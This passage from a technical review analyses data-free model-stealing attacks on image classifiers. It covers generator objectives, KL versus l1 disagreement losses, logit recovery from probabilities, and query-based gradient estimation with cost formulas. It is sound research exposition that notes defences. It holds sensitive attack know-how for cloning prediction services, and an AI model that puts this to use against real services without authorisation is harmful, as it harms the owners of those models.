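$D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the disagreement loss that MAZE already used. The squared term in $\mathcal{L}_D$ keeps the critic's gradient close to length 1, so that moving an image by one unit of distance changes its score by about one. Without this constraint, the critic could widen the gap between real and generated scores indefinitely by scaling up its outputs. With it, the widest possible gap in average score equals the Wasserstein distance between the real and generated images. The same distance appears in Cheng and colleagues' bound on how far agreement carries over to real images, so the critic estimates the quantity that makes that bound loose. With only 100 real images,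 though, the critic measures the distance to those images rather than to the whole training distribution.

The generator receives the sum of two gradients. The disagreement gradient is estimated from queries. The critic's gradient is exact and needs no queries, because the attacker owns the critic. Kariyappa and colleagues set $\lambda = 10$, so if the penalty works as intended, the critic's gradient has a length of about 10 for every image, however small the disagreement is. They update the critic ten times in each round of the attack.

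They then compared how many queries each version needed for a student with 90% of the victim's accuracy:

| Victim | MAZE | MAZE-PD | Reported reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | over 30 million | 2.5 million | over 12 times |
| SVHN | 1.25 million | 0.675 million | 2 times |
| GTSRB | 30 million | 1.25 million | 24 times |
| CIFAR-10 | 30 million | 10 million | 3 times |

These ratios are rough because Kariyappa and colleagues tried only seven query budgets. On GTSRB, MAZE passed the 90% mark somewhere between 20 and 30 million queries, and MAZE-PD passed it somewhere between 0.625 and 1.25 million, so MAZE-PD could need anywhere from 16 to 48 times fewer queries. The SVHN entry of 0.675 million isn't one of the seven budgets and is probably a misprint for 0.625 million. The Fashion-MNIST entry for MAZE conflicts with the same paper's main results, in which MAZE reaches 91% of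 that victim's accuracy with 30 million queries.

Even so, a hundred images help. MAZE-PD's students reached 97% to 100% of the victim's accuracy on all four datasets, compared with 91% to 99% for MAZE. The images alone don't explain these results. Kariyappa and colleagues gave the same number of training images to an older attack, Jacobian-based dataset augmentation, which makes new queries by altering the images it has. Its students reached less than 30% of the victim's accuracy on every dataset except Fashion-MNIST. MAZE-PD's sample images also look different from MAZE's, showing something like a garment, a traffic sign, the digit 8 and a car, each distinct from its background.

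### A discriminator trained on unrelated images

Sanyal, Addepalli and Babu (2022), in *Towards Data-Free Model Stealing in a Hard Label Setting*, assume that the attacker has none of the victim's training images and sees only hard labels. Their attack, DFMS-HL, trains the discriminator on proxy data, meaning other images that merely guide the generator. The discriminator $D$ is the ordinary GAN kind and maximises

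$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{proxy}}\left[\log D(x)\right] + \mathbb{E}_z\left[\log\big(1 - D(G(z))\big)\right]$$

while the generator minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_G = \mathbb{E}_z\left[\log\big(1 - D(G(z))\big)\right] + \lambda_{\text{div}} \sum_{j=1}^{K} \bar{s}_j \log \bar{s}_j$$

Here $\bar{s}_j$ is the student's average probability for class $j$ over a batch, so the second term is a class-entropy term like DAFL's, but computed from the student's outputs instead of the teacher's. The generator's loss has no term for disagreement between the student and the victim. The victim only labels images for the student, which trains on those labels with ordinary cross-entropy.

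The discriminator's gradient has a known weakness. Write $D(x)$ as the sigmoid of a raw score $r(x)$. Then

$$\nabla_x \log\big(1 - D(x)\big) = -D(x)\,\nabla_x r(x)$$

If the discriminator gives an image only a 1% chance of being real, the gradient shrinks to 1% of the raw score's gradient, so the generator learns least from its worst images. A Wasserstein critic doesn't have this problem. DFMS-HL probably lessens it by starting with a generator already trained as a normal GAN on the proxy images.

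The attack then trains a first student with 50,000 queries and uses that student to tune the generator for class balance. It trains a new student on the tuned generator's images with another 50,000 queries. After that, it alternates one generator step with one student step for up to 8 million queries.

Sanyal and colleagues tried several sources of proxy images against a CIFAR-10 victim model. One was a set of forty CIFAR-100 classes, including furniture, flowers and food containers, that did not overlap with the victim's classes. Another was a subset of ten of those classes. They also generated 50,000 artificial images of triangles, rectangles, circles and ellipses on plain backgrounds. In addition, they tested a soft-label version of the attack with 20 million queries.

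| Proxy images | Student accuracy, hard labels | Student accuracy, soft labels |
|---|---|---|
| 40 CIFAR-100 classes | 92.1% | 94.0% |
| 10 CIFAR-100 classes | 85.5% | 90.9% |
| Drawn shapes | 84.5% | 91.2% |
| *Victim's own accuracy* | *95.6%* | *95.6%* |

The drawn shapes work nearly as well as photographs from ten classes. With SVHN house numbers as the proxy, the student reached 84.8% with hard labels, so real images are not always better proxies than drawn shapes. The shapes are much less useful against a victim with more classes. For a CIFAR-100 victim with 78.5% accuracy, the student reached 72.8% with CIFAR-10 photographs as the proxy but only 43.6% with shapes.

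An attacker who has proxy photographs could skip the generator and send them directly to the victim, as Knockoff Nets does. For a smaller CIFAR-10 victim with 82.5% accuracy, Sanyal and colleagues report that Knockoff Nets reached 65.7% with photographs from forty CIFAR-100 classes and 46.6% with ten. DFMS-HL reached 76.0% and 71.4% using only hard labels. The generator is most useful when photographs are scarce. Part of its advantage must come from the number of images, since the forty classes contain only 24,000 photographs and DFMS-HL sends millions of different images.

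In an attack that used drawn shapes, the student's accuracy fell from 67.0% to 57.1% when the discriminator was no longer updated, and the generated images degenerated within a few epochs. The victim's accuracy was 80.2%. The choice of shapes can matter even more. In a separate test on a stronger victim, the student reached 56.3% accuracy with small shapes alone, 80.3% with large shapes alone, and 85.9% with a mixture.

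### Is it still data-free?

Kariyappa and colleagues call an attack "data-free" only if the attacker has neither the victim's training data nor a good way to sample from the same distribution, and every query is synthetic. They put MAZE-PD in a separate partial-data category, and attacks that send public images, such as Knockoff Nets, in a surrogate-data category. In their data-free setting, the test set is used only to report results.

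Sanyal and colleagues use "data-free" in two ways. They call their attack data-free in the broad sense that it uses none of the victim's training data, even when the discriminator learns from CIFAR-100 photographs. But in their results tables, the data-free column contains only the runs with drawn shapes. They also list Knockoff Nets among the methods that need data in one table and mark it as data-free in another.

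The looser sense makes some comparisons misleading. DFMS-HL reaches 92.1% with only hard labels, compared with 88.1% for Truong and colleagues' attack, but its figure depends on photographs from the same large collection as CIFAR-10. With drawn shapes and hard labels, it reaches 84.5%. The fairest comparison uses drawn shapes, soft labels and the same 20 million queries, and Sanyal and colleagues' method still scores higher there, at 91.2% to 88.1%.

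It seems reasonable to call the version that uses drawn shapes data-free, because anyone can produce them without knowing what the victim classifies. The shapes are still data in a weak sense, since a person chose them to look somewhat like objects against a background. A method that needs photographs is better described as using proxy data, and MAZE-PD is better described as using partial data. Looser uses of real images can be easy to miss. For example, DAFL trains without any, but Chen and colleagues chose its weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for MNIST using 10,000 real training images set aside for validation.

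### Keeping the classes balanced

A generator can produce images that all belong to a few classes, and the student then learns little about the rest. This is especially harmful with hard labels, which name only one class. DAFL and DFMS-HL both address it with the entropy of the average prediction. For a batch of $N$ images with predicted probabilities $p_j(x_i)$,

$$\bar{p}_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_j(x_i), \qquad H(\bar{p}) = -\sum_{j=1}^{K} \bar{p}_j \log \bar{p}_j$$

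The generator trains to make $H$ large. Consider a batch of ten images and a network with ten classes. If the network is certain about every image and each image belongs to a different class, every $\bar{p}_j$ is 0.1 and

$$H = -10 \times 0.1 \times \log 0.1 \approx 2.303$$

which is the maximum. If all ten images belong to one class, that class has an average of 1 and $H = -1 \times \log 1 = 0$.

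The entropy term acts on the whole batch. The derivative of $-H$ with respect to $p_j(x_i)$ is $(\log \bar{p}_j + 1)/N$. The logarithm is about −4.6 for a class whose average probability over the batch is 0.01 and about −0.7 for one whose average is 0.5, so lowering the loss moves probability from the common class to the rare one.

However, high entropy doesn't guarantee a useful batch. If the network gives all ten classes a probability of 0.1 for every image, the average is also perfectly even.

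| Batch of ten images | Entropy of the average prediction | One-hot loss |
|---|---|---|
| One certain image per class | 2.303 | 0 |
| Five certain images in each of two classes | 0.693 | 0 |
| Ten certain images in one class | 0 | 0 |
| Ten images with 0.1 for every class | 2.303 | 2.303 |

Only the first batch does well on both measures, which helps to explain what happened when Chen and colleagues switched DAFL's terms on and off for MNIST:

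| Terms in the generator's loss | Student accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (untrained generator) | 88.01% |
| Class entropy | 88.14% |
| One-hot | 78.77% |
| Activation | 15.95% |
| One-hot and activation | 42.07% |
| Activation and class entropy | 95.53% |
| One-hot and class entropy | 97.25% |
| All three | 98.20% |

Without the class-entropy term, training the generator produces a worse student than leaving it untrained. Chen and colleagues attribute this to unbalanced images. Class entropy alone adds almost nothing, perhaps because ambiguous images satisfy it. Together with the one-hot term, it brings the student within two percentage points of the teacher's 98.91% accuracy.

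Later methods reuse these terms alongside disagreement. *Learning to Retain while Acquiring* (2023), which is about adversarial distillation, defines all three for its generator.

The class-entropy term rewards batches that are balanced across classes, but 64 images that the victim classifies confidently can cover at most 64 of the 101 classes in Caltech101. This may be one reason why DAFL failed on that dataset when Fang and colleagues ran it with batches of 64. The term also assumes that the victim's classes are equally common. *Conditional Generative Data-free Knowledge Distillation* (2021) notes that the term needs adjusting for imbalanced tasks, but an attacker may not know how common each class is.

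In DFMS-HL the class balance depends on how accurately the student classifies the generated images, because the attacker can't send gradients through the victim. The first student, trained partly on grey drawn shapes, classified only 44.6% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, but the diversity term still worked. The generator began with very few images in three of the ten classes, and its output became nearly even only when the term was included. Sanyal and colleagues report that this raised the student's accuracy by 6%. The term's exact weight had little effect on accuracy, which stayed between 69.1% and 69.7% in a test that varied $\lambda_{\text{div}}$ from 100 to 1,000.

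### Does disagreement keep the images diverse by itself?

These results can be reconciled with Fang and colleagues' claim that adversarial distillation corrects mode collapse by itself. Their argument is about repetition, and a generator can avoid repetition without balancing its classes. For example, it could satisfy the adversarial objective with a thousand different images that the teacher classifies as frogs, as long as the student gets each of them wrong.

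The ablations of DAFL and DFMS-HL show that a generator needs a class term when its other terms don't depend on what the student has already learned. They don't test Fang and colleagues' claim, because neither generator has a disagreement loss. Micaelli and Storkey's nearly even spread of predicted classes supports the claim, since it came from disagreement without a class term.

The best evidence on the other side comes from Zhao and colleagues, whose generator objective did include disagreement. On ImageNet, with 1,000 classes, they report mode collapse and replace the single generator with ten, each covering 100 classes. Their student reached 59.8%, compared with 73.3% for the teacher and 20.6% for Fang and colleagues' method. They don't report how many classes the generators produced, and the two methods differ in more than the number of generators, so the gap can't be attributed to collapse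 alone. Disagreement may be enough to spread images over ten classes but not over a thousand. A direct test would train the same disagreement-based generator with and without a class term and count the classes it produces.

| Method | Discriminator | Data and access needed | Effect on the inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues; Truong and colleagues | Victim and student together | No images; Fang and colleagues need the teacher's weights, Truong and colleagues need soft labels | Images on which the networks disagree, with no pressure towards realism or class balance |
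| DAFL (Chen and colleagues) | Fixed teacher | No images for training; the teacher's weights and internal features | Images that the teacher classifies confidently, spread evenly over classes |
| Zhao and colleagues | Fixed teacher, plus teacher and student together | No images; the teacher's weights and stored feature statistics | Images that match the teacher's stored statistics and also expose disagreement |
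| MAZE-PD (Kariyappa and colleagues) | Wasserstein critic, plus victim and student together | 100 of the victim's training images; soft labels | Images that resemble the training data and also expose disagreement |
| DFMS-HL (Sanyal and colleagues) | Real/fake discriminator trained on proxy images | Unrelated photographs or drawn shapes; hard labels | Images that resemble the proxy data, spread evenly over the student's predicted classes |

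## How disagreement is measured and why the generator's gradient vanishes

The min-max objective can use any disagreement loss that is zero when the two models' outputs match and positive otherwise, but some work better than others. When Truong and colleagues replaced the loss in their attack with the one most common in distillation, the student's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by 11 percentage points. They attribute the drop to the generator's gradient shrinking as the student improves.

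### Two measures of disagreement

The usual loss in distillation is the KL divergence. For $K$ classes it is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{KL}}(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{K} V_i(x) \log \frac{V_i(x)}{S_i(x)}$$

Each term is the logarithm of the ratio between the victim's and the student's probabilities, weighted by the victim's probability. A class to which the victim assigns a very low probability therefore adds little to the loss, even if the student's probability for it is ten times too high.

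Truong and colleagues instead use the $\ell_1$ distance between the victim's logits $v_i$ and the student's logits $s_i$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\ell_1}(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{K} \lvert v_i(x) - s_i(x) \rvert$$

Here every class counts equally. The mean absolute error (MAE) that Fang and colleagues use for distillation is the same kind of sum, divided by the number of outputs.

The two losses can differ greatly on the same predictions. Suppose that in a two-class problem the victim gives the first class a probability of 0.999 and the student gives it 0.99. The KL divergence is 0.0067, close to the zero that means perfect agreement. If each model's two logits average zero, the victim's are about ±3.45 and the student's about ±2.30, so the $\ell_1$ distance between the logits is 2.3.

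### Why the KL gradient shrinks

Below, $\nabla$ denotes the gradient with respect to the image. Differentiating the KL divergence gives

$$\nabla \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{KL}} = \sum_i \left[ \log\frac{V_i}{S_i}\,\nabla V_i + \nabla V_i - \frac{V_i}{S_i}\,\nabla S_i \right]$$

The victim's probabilities sum to one for every image, so their gradients sum to zero and the middle term disappears.

Now let $\delta_i = V_i/S_i - 1$ be the relative error for class $i$. When the student is close to the victim, $\delta_i$ is small and $\log(1+\delta_i) \approx \delta_i$, so

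$$\nabla \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{KL}} \approx \sum_i \left[ \delta_i \nabla V_i - (1+\delta_i)\nabla S_i \right] = \sum_i \delta_i \left(\nabla V_i - \nabla S_i\right)$$

The last step holds because the student's gradients also sum to zero. The relative error multiplies every term, so a class with a 1% error contributes only 1% of the difference between the two models' gradients.

The gradient of the $\ell_1$ distance is

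$$\nabla \mathcal{L}_{\ell_1} = \sum_i \operatorname{sign}(v_i - s_i)\left(\nabla v_i - \nabla s_i\right)$$

This contains the sign of each error but not its size. An error of 0.01 has the same weight as an error of 1.

The KL formula contains gradients of probabilities and the $\ell_1$ formula contains gradients of logits. Truong and colleagues connect them with an upper bound, by proving that the softmax's matrix of derivatives can't lengthen a vector. Substituting those derivatives directly gives a simpler comparison. To the same approximation,

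$$\nabla \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{KL}} \approx \sum_i (V_i - S_i)\left(\nabla v_i - \nabla s_i\right)$$

Both formulas now add up the same differences between logit gradients. The $\ell_1$ distance weights each one by +1 or −1, and the KL divergence weights it by the error in the probability, which goes to zero as the student approaches the victim.

Fang and colleagues had already made this argument for distillation. They object to both the KL divergence and the mean squared error (MSE), whose weights are also proportional to the errors. They write that once the student fits the generated images, either loss leaves the generator with decaying gradients and produces a "dying minmax game".

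### A worked example

Suppose the victim assigns probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to three classes. The student first assigns 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, then 0.69, 0.21 and 0.1 after more training. To compute the $\ell_1$ distance, the attacker converts the probabilities to logits that average zero by taking the logarithm of each probability and subtracting the mean of the three logarithms.

| | Student at 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | Student at 0.69, 0.21, 0.1 | Reduction |
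|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 0.0268 | 0.00031 | about 85-fold |
| $\ell_1$ distance | 0.64 | 0.075 | about 9-fold |
| Weights in the KL gradient | 0.1, −0.1, 0 | 0.01, −0.01, 0 | 10-fold |
| Weights in the $\ell_1$ gradient | +1, −1, +1 | +1, −1, +1 | none |

The losses fall by very different amounts, but the generator depends on the gradients in the last two rows. When the two models nearly match, the KL divergence behaves like a squared error, so making the errors ten times smaller makes the loss roughly a hundred times smaller and its gradient ten times smaller. The $\ell_1$ distance shrinks roughly in line with the errors, and the weights in its gradient don't shrink at all.

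The third class shows a drawback of using only signs. The student's probability for it is exactly right both times, but its centred logit is slightly off because the errors in the other two classes shift the mean. This tiny error gets the same weight as the larger ones.

### A hypothesis without a proof

Truong and colleagues hypothesize that the KL gradient becomes much smaller than the $\ell_1$ gradient. They state that they can't prove this rigorously without further assumptions about the data or about how the student converges. They compare the two sums term by term, but terms in a sum can cancel.

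The inequality doesn't hold for every image. For example, let the probability errors for three classes be 0.03, −0.01 and −0.02, with logit errors of the same signs, and let the differences between the models' logit gradients be $0$, $g$ and $-g$. The $\ell_1$ terms are then $0$, $-g$ and $+g$, which sum to zero, while the KL terms sum to $0.01g$. The hypothesis is still plausible, because exact cancellation is unlikely over thousands of colour values.

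The $\ell_1$ gradient also vanishes if the student matches the victim on an image and on all the images near it. The two models' logit gradients are then equal, so every term is zero whatever its weight. No loss could avoid this, because the models don't disagree anywhere near the image.

Truong and colleagues measured the KL and $\ell_1$ gradients during attacks on CIFAR-10. The KL gradient became much smaller as the student's accuracy approached the victim's. The $\ell_1$ gradient also shrank, but more slowly and by less.

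They also suggest that the vanishing gradients cause the lower accuracy, which is harder to establish. They trained the generator with Adam, an optimiser that divides each step by the recent size of the gradients. If all the gradients became ten times smaller, Adam's steps would soon be about as large as before. The KL divergence could still do harm by giving less weight to images where the disagreement is small. It could also harm the student, which trains with plain gradient descent and so takes smaller steps when gradients are smaller. Because the student and generator share one loss in this attack, changing it affects both, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

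### Recovering logits from probabilities

A prediction service normally returns probabilities, so the attacker has to reconstruct the victim's logits before computing the $\ell_1$ distance. Taking the logarithm of the softmax gives

$$\log V_i(x) = v_i(x) + C(x), \qquad C(x) = -\log \sum_{j=1}^{K} \exp v_j(x)$$

The offset $C(x)$ is the same for every class but changes from image to image. Some attacks that craft adversarial examples avoid the problem because their losses use only the difference between two logits, in which the offset cancels. The $\ell_1$ distance uses each logit separately, so Truong and colleagues remove the offset by subtracting the mean log-probability:

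$$v_i^{*}(x) = \log V_i(x) - \overline{\log V(x)} = v_i(x) - \overline{v(x)}$$

The bars denote averages over the $K$ classes. For example, logits of 2, 1 and 0 give log-probabilities of about −0.41, −1.41 and −2.41. Their mean is −1.41, and subtracting it gives 1, 0 and −1. The differences between classes are correct, but each value is 1 too low because the original logits averaged 1. The method recovers the true logits only when their mean is zero for each image.

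Truong and colleagues tested a ResNet-34, a DenseNet-121 and a VGG-16, and the mean logit of each was within 0.00002 of zero. The recovered logits were off by no more than about that amount on average. Uncorrected log-probabilities were off by 3.9 to 5.0, even though the logits are only of order 1.

The logits probably average zero because of how classifiers are ordinarily trained. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss, the standard loss for classifiers, changes the last layer's weights by amounts that sum to zero across the classes, so plain gradient descent does not change their average. Weight decay, a common setting that pulls all weights towards zero, gradually shrinks that average to zero. A victim trained differently might have logits with a different mean.

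Not knowing the original mean should matter little to an attacker, because the softmax turns the recovered logits into exactly the victim's probabilities whatever that mean was. The same is true of uncorrected log-probabilities, but they are harder for the student to match. It has to learn the right differences between its logits and also make their exponentials sum to one on every image, even though that sum has no effect on its predictions.

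The method needs a sufficiently precise probability for every class. Suppose a service with ten classes rounds to four decimal places, and the true probability of one class is 0.0000001. The attacker sees zero, which has no logarithm. If the attacker substitutes 0.0001, the log-probability of that class rises by 6.9 and the mean log-probability rises by 0.69, so the recovered logits of the other nine classes are all 0.69 too low. With hard labels, the attacker can't recover the logits at all.

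### What happened when the loss changed

Truong and colleagues ran their attack with each of three losses:

| Loss | CIFAR-10, 20 million queries | SVHN, 2 million queries |
|---|---|---|
| $\ell_1$ on recovered logits | 88.1% | 95.2% |
| KL divergence | 76.7% | 84.7% |
| $\ell_1$ on uncorrected log-probabilities | 73.2% | 94.4% |
| *Victim's own accuracy* | *95.5%* | *96.2%* |

Using the KL divergence lowers the student's accuracy by more than ten points on both datasets. On CIFAR-10, the learning curve also rises more slowly and flattens earlier. On SVHN, the student reaches 84.7%, barely above the 84.1% reached in the earlier test with random-noise queries. The two experiments trained the student differently, but the comparison suggests that the generator added very little when the loss was KL.

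The logit correction has a much less consistent effect, adding 15 points on CIFAR-10 but less than one on SVHN. On CIFAR-10, the $\ell_1$ distance does worse than the KL divergence without the correction and better with it.

This ablation changes two things at once, because the KL divergence compares probabilities and the $\ell_1$ distance compares logits. A student trained on logits also has to match the victim on unlikely classes, which might help it even if the generator's gradient stayed the same.

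Fang and colleagues provide a cleaner test because they had exact gradients, which ruled out errors in estimating the teacher's gradient. They distilled a CIFAR-10 teacher with four losses: MAE, MSE, the KL divergence, and the sum of MSE and MAE. MAE gave the most accurate student. Comparing MAE with MSE is most informative, because both use the same outputs and differ mainly in whether the size of an error affects the gradient.

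But vanishing gradients can't explain why MAE also did better than the sum of MSE and MAE. The sum's gradient includes MAE's, so it doesn't vanish either. The squared term may do harm by giving too much weight to images on which the models differ greatly. Fang and colleagues find that even MAE alone can push the generator towards such images, and for segmentation they use a logarithmic version of the generator's loss.

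### Good results with KL

MAZE, the attack by Kariyappa and colleagues, uses the KL divergence for both the student and the generator, and its reported accuracies are high. With 30 million queries, its students reached the following accuracies:

| Victim | Classes | Victim's accuracy | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 10 | 91.0% | 82.9% |
| SVHN | 10 | 95.3% | 94.3% |
| GTSRB | 43 | 97.4% | 88.3% |
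| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 92.3% | 89.9% |

Truong and colleagues' $\ell_1$ attack also reached 89.9% on CIFAR-10 with the same number of queries, against a more accurate victim. MAZE updates its generator by plain gradient descent, which lacks Adam's rescaling, so shrinking gradients should hurt it more.

If MAZE's figures are right, an attack can succeed using the KL divergence, possibly because its gradient vanishes only on images where the student already matches the victim. A generator that keeps finding new disagreements would rarely produce such images.

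However, MAZE is weak evidence about the loss because it differs from the $\ell_1$ attack in many other ways. It has a different victim and student, and it estimates gradients from ten random directions instead of one. It also retrains the student on stored queries (replay), which raised accuracy by 7.3% on average in Kariyappa and colleagues' own test. Truong and colleagues could not reproduce MAZE's CIFAR-10 result.

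Results for the $\ell_1$ attack vary widely too. Truong and colleagues report a student accuracy of 89.9% on CIFAR-10, but when Nguyen and colleagues reran the attack with 30 million queries, the student reached 59.1%. That gap is more than twice the 11-point difference between KL and $\ell_1$ in the ablation, so comparing accuracies from different papers can't show which loss is better.

Distillation allows the KL divergence and MAE to be compared without estimated gradients. *Conditional Pseudo-Supervised Contrast for Data-Free Knowledge Distillation* lists results for Micaelli and Storkey's method, which uses the KL divergence, and for Fang and colleagues' method, which uses MAE. WRN stands for wide residual network, and the two numbers after it give its depth and width.

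| Teacher and student | CIFAR-10, KL method | CIFAR-10, MAE method | CIFAR-100, KL method | CIFAR-100, MAE method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34, ResNet-18 | 93.3% | 93.3% | 67.7% | 67.7% |
| VGG-11, ResNet-18 | 89.5% | 90.9% | 34.7% | 55.9% |
| WRN-40-2, WRN-16-2 | 89.7% | 91.4% | 28.4% | 35.0% |
| WRN-40-2, WRN-40-1 | 89.7% | 90.0% | 29.7% | 58.5% |
| ResNet-18, MobileNetV2 | 84.5% | 85.7% | 46.7% | 48.3% |

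The methods tie for the ResNet-34 teacher and ResNet-18 student, the pair with which Truong and colleagues lost 11 points by using KL. For the other four pairs, the MAE method is ahead by at most two points on CIFAR-10 but by as many as 29 on CIFAR-100. Micaelli and Storkey's method also compares the two networks' internal activations, so the loss function is not the only difference. Still, the results suggest that the KL divergence is a bigger disadvantage with a hundred classes than with ten.

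### Combined losses for many classes

With many classes, most probabilities are close to zero. If the victim gives a class a probability of 0.001 and the student gives it 0.002, the student's value is twice the victim's, but that class has a weight of only −0.001 in the KL gradient. Measured on the logits, the same error is about 0.69.

For this reason, *Conditional Pseudo-Supervised Contrast for Data-Free Knowledge Distillation* adds a second term to the KL divergence, the logarithm of the $\ell_2$ distance between the two models' outputs. The $\ell_2$ distance is the square root of the summed squared errors, so each of its gradient weights is an error divided by the total distance. Together the weights always form a vector of length 1, so they don't all shrink as the student improves. Taking the logarithm doesn't make the gradient vanish either.

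The paper appeared in the journal *Pattern Recognition* in 2023, although the preprint dates from 2025. It tests the two terms separately and together, with a WRN-40-2 teacher and a WRN-16-2 student. Tiny-ImageNet is a set of small photographs in 200 classes.

| Loss | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 90.0% | 66.3% | 45.1% |
| Logarithm of $\ell_2$ distance | 91.4% | 67.2% | 47.4% |
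| Both | 92.3% | 67.7% | 48.8% |

The combination is best on all three datasets, but its gain over KL alone doesn't grow steadily with the number of classes. The gain is 2.3 points with ten classes, 1.4 with a hundred and 3.8 with two hundred. An extraction attacker with soft labels could compute both terms, but these experiments used exact gradients, which the attacker doesn't have.

### What later attacks use

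Beetham and colleagues use the $\ell_1$ distance for soft labels and cite Truong and colleagues' result as the reason, so their choice is not independent evidence for that result. For hard labels, they train the students with cross-entropy. For fixed victim outputs, cross-entropy differs from the KL divergence only by a constant, so both losses give the student the same gradient. Their generator still uses the $\ell_1$ distance, but computed between the outputs of two students.

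Nguyen and colleagues (2025) also train their students with cross-entropy on hard labels. Their generator maximises the standard deviation of the students' probabilities, and a class-entropy term keeps the images balanced across classes. All their experiments use two students. The standard deviation of two numbers $a$ and $b$ is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{2}\left[\left(\frac{a-b}{2}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{b-a}{2}\right)^2\right]} = \frac{\lvert a-b \rvert}{2}$$

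For each class, their measure is therefore half the absolute difference, which is another form of the $\ell_1$ distance. But it compares probabilities instead of logits, so its gradient can still become small when both students are very confident.

Cross-entropy and KL remain common losses in 2025 work. Cheng and colleagues describe both as common in their analysis of extraction, and *Explore the vulnerability of black-box models via diffusion models* (2025) trains its student with cross-entropy. *DiMEx* (2026) replaces the gradient-trained generator with Bayesian optimisation, which uses the scores of earlier trials to choose the next one. It searches over the inputs of a pretrained diffusion model, a type of image generator. Standard Bayesian optimisation needs only the scores, so a vanishing image gradient would not stop the search.

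## Estimating the generator's gradient from queries

To train the generator by gradient ascent, the attacker needs the victim's gradient, but a prediction service returns only outputs. Kariyappa et al. and Truong et al., working at about the same time, used the same workaround. They change each generated image very slightly, query the victim again, and use the change in the disagreement loss to estimate the gradient. This is called zeroth-order gradient estimation because it uses only a function's values, not its derivatives.

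### Why only the generator needs it

When the attacker updates the student, the image $x$ stays fixed. The chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \theta_S} = \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial S(x)}\,\frac{\partial S(x)}{\partial \theta_S}$$

The first factor depends on the victim's answer $V(x)$, which the attacker already has, and the second comes from backpropagation through the student. Neither contains a derivative of $V$.

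Changing the generator's weights changes the image, and both networks' outputs change with it:

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \theta_G} = \left(\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial V(x)}\,\frac{\partial V(x)}{\partial x} + \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial S(x)}\,\frac{\partial S(x)}{\partial x}\right)\frac{\partial x}{\partial \theta_G}$$

The attacker can compute everything here except $\partial V(x)/\partial x$, which requires the victim's weights. Both attacks estimate all of $\partial \mathcal{L}/\partial x$ and then backpropagate the estimate through the generator.

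### The forward-difference estimate

Let $d$ be the number of values in the image, $u$ a random direction of length 1, and $\epsilon$ a small step. The forward-difference estimate from one direction is

$$\hat{g}(x; u) = d\,\frac{\mathcal{L}(x + \epsilon u) - \mathcal{L}(x)}{\epsilon}\,u$$

The fraction is the slope of the loss along $u$. Multiplying by $u$ turns the slope into a vector, and the factor $d$ compensates for measuring only one of $d$ dimensions. With $m$ directions, the attacker averages the $m$ estimates. Both attacks use $\epsilon = 0.001$.

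For example, suppose an image has only two values and the true gradient is $(3, 4)$. Along $u = (1, 0)$ the slope is 3, so the estimate is $2 \times 3 \times (1, 0) = (6, 0)$. Along $u = (0, 1)$ the estimate is $(0, 8)$. Neither estimate is right, but their average is exactly $(3, 4)$. Random directions are rarely at right angles in two dimensions, but the average over many of them still approaches the true gradient if the step is small.

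A single estimate is much worse for a CIFAR-10 image, which has $32 \times 32 \times 3 = 3{,}072$ values. The cosine of the angle between a random direction and the true gradient is typically about $1/\sqrt{3072} \approx 0.018$, so the estimate lies about 89 degrees from the true gradient. The factor $d$ also makes the estimate about 55 times too long. Averaging estimates from ten directions reduces the angle only to about 87 degrees.

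Measuring every coordinate separately would give a nearly exact gradient, but it takes 3,073 queries per image. One generator update on a batch of 256 images would use 786,688 queries, so a query budget of 20 million would run out after 25 updates. Truong and colleagues reject this method because it needs too many queries.

### Perturbing images instead of weights

The attacker could skip the chain rule and perturb the generator's weights directly. But according to both papers, the generator has millions of weights, so a random direction would be even closer to perpendicular to the true gradient. With one million weights, the typical cosine of the angle between them is 0.001.

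Perturbing the weights would also waste queries. It changes every image in the batch, so with 256 images, one direction takes 256 extra queries and gives one slope. Perturbing the images instead gives 256 slopes, one for each image, from the same number of queries.

The generator ends with a hyperbolic tangent (tanh) to keep image values between −1 and 1. Adding $\epsilon u$ to a finished image can push a value outside this range, and the victim might then reject the query. A typical change is only about 0.00002, but that is enough to take 0.99999 past 1. Both attacks therefore perturb the values just before the tanh. If $a$ denotes those values, the two queries are $\tanh(a)$ and $\tanh(a + \epsilon u)$, which are always valid. The attacks then estimate $\partial \mathcal{L}/\partial a$ and backpropagate it through the rest of the generator.

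Such small changes require a service with high numerical precision. In an ordinary 8-bit image, neighbouring colour levels are about 0.008 apart on this scale, so rounding would remove the change from all but a few values. Rounding the answers can also hide the change. If a probability's gradient has length 1, the step typically changes that probability by about 0.00002, so a service that rounds to four decimal places would usually return the same number before and after the step. The attacker could take larger steps, but this would make the estimate less accurate wherever the loss curves. Researchers who run the victim themselves don't face this problem.

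Hard labels are an extreme case of rounding. The top class almost never changes over such a small step, so nearly all the measured difference comes from the student, whose gradient the attacker could have computed without any queries. Kariyappa and colleagues suggest returning only hard labels as a defence, but point out that some legitimate customers need the probabilities. Beetham and colleagues ran Truong and colleagues' attack with hard labels, replacing the $\ell_1$ loss with multi-margin loss, a classification loss that did about 12% better than cross-entropy. With hard labels, the student's accuracy fell from 88.1% to 68.4% on CIFAR-10 and from 26.5% to 6.9% on CIFAR-100. The gradient estimate can't account for the whole fall, because hard labels also give the student less information.

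### What the estimate costs

Each generator update needs one query for the original image and one for each direction, while each student update needs one query per image. With batch size $B$, $n_G$ generator steps and $n_S$ student steps, one iteration costs

$$B\left(n_G(m + 1) + n_S\right)$$

Kariyappa and colleagues use a batch of 128, one generator step, five student steps and ten directions:

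$$128 \times (11 + 5) = 2{,}048 \text{ queries}$$

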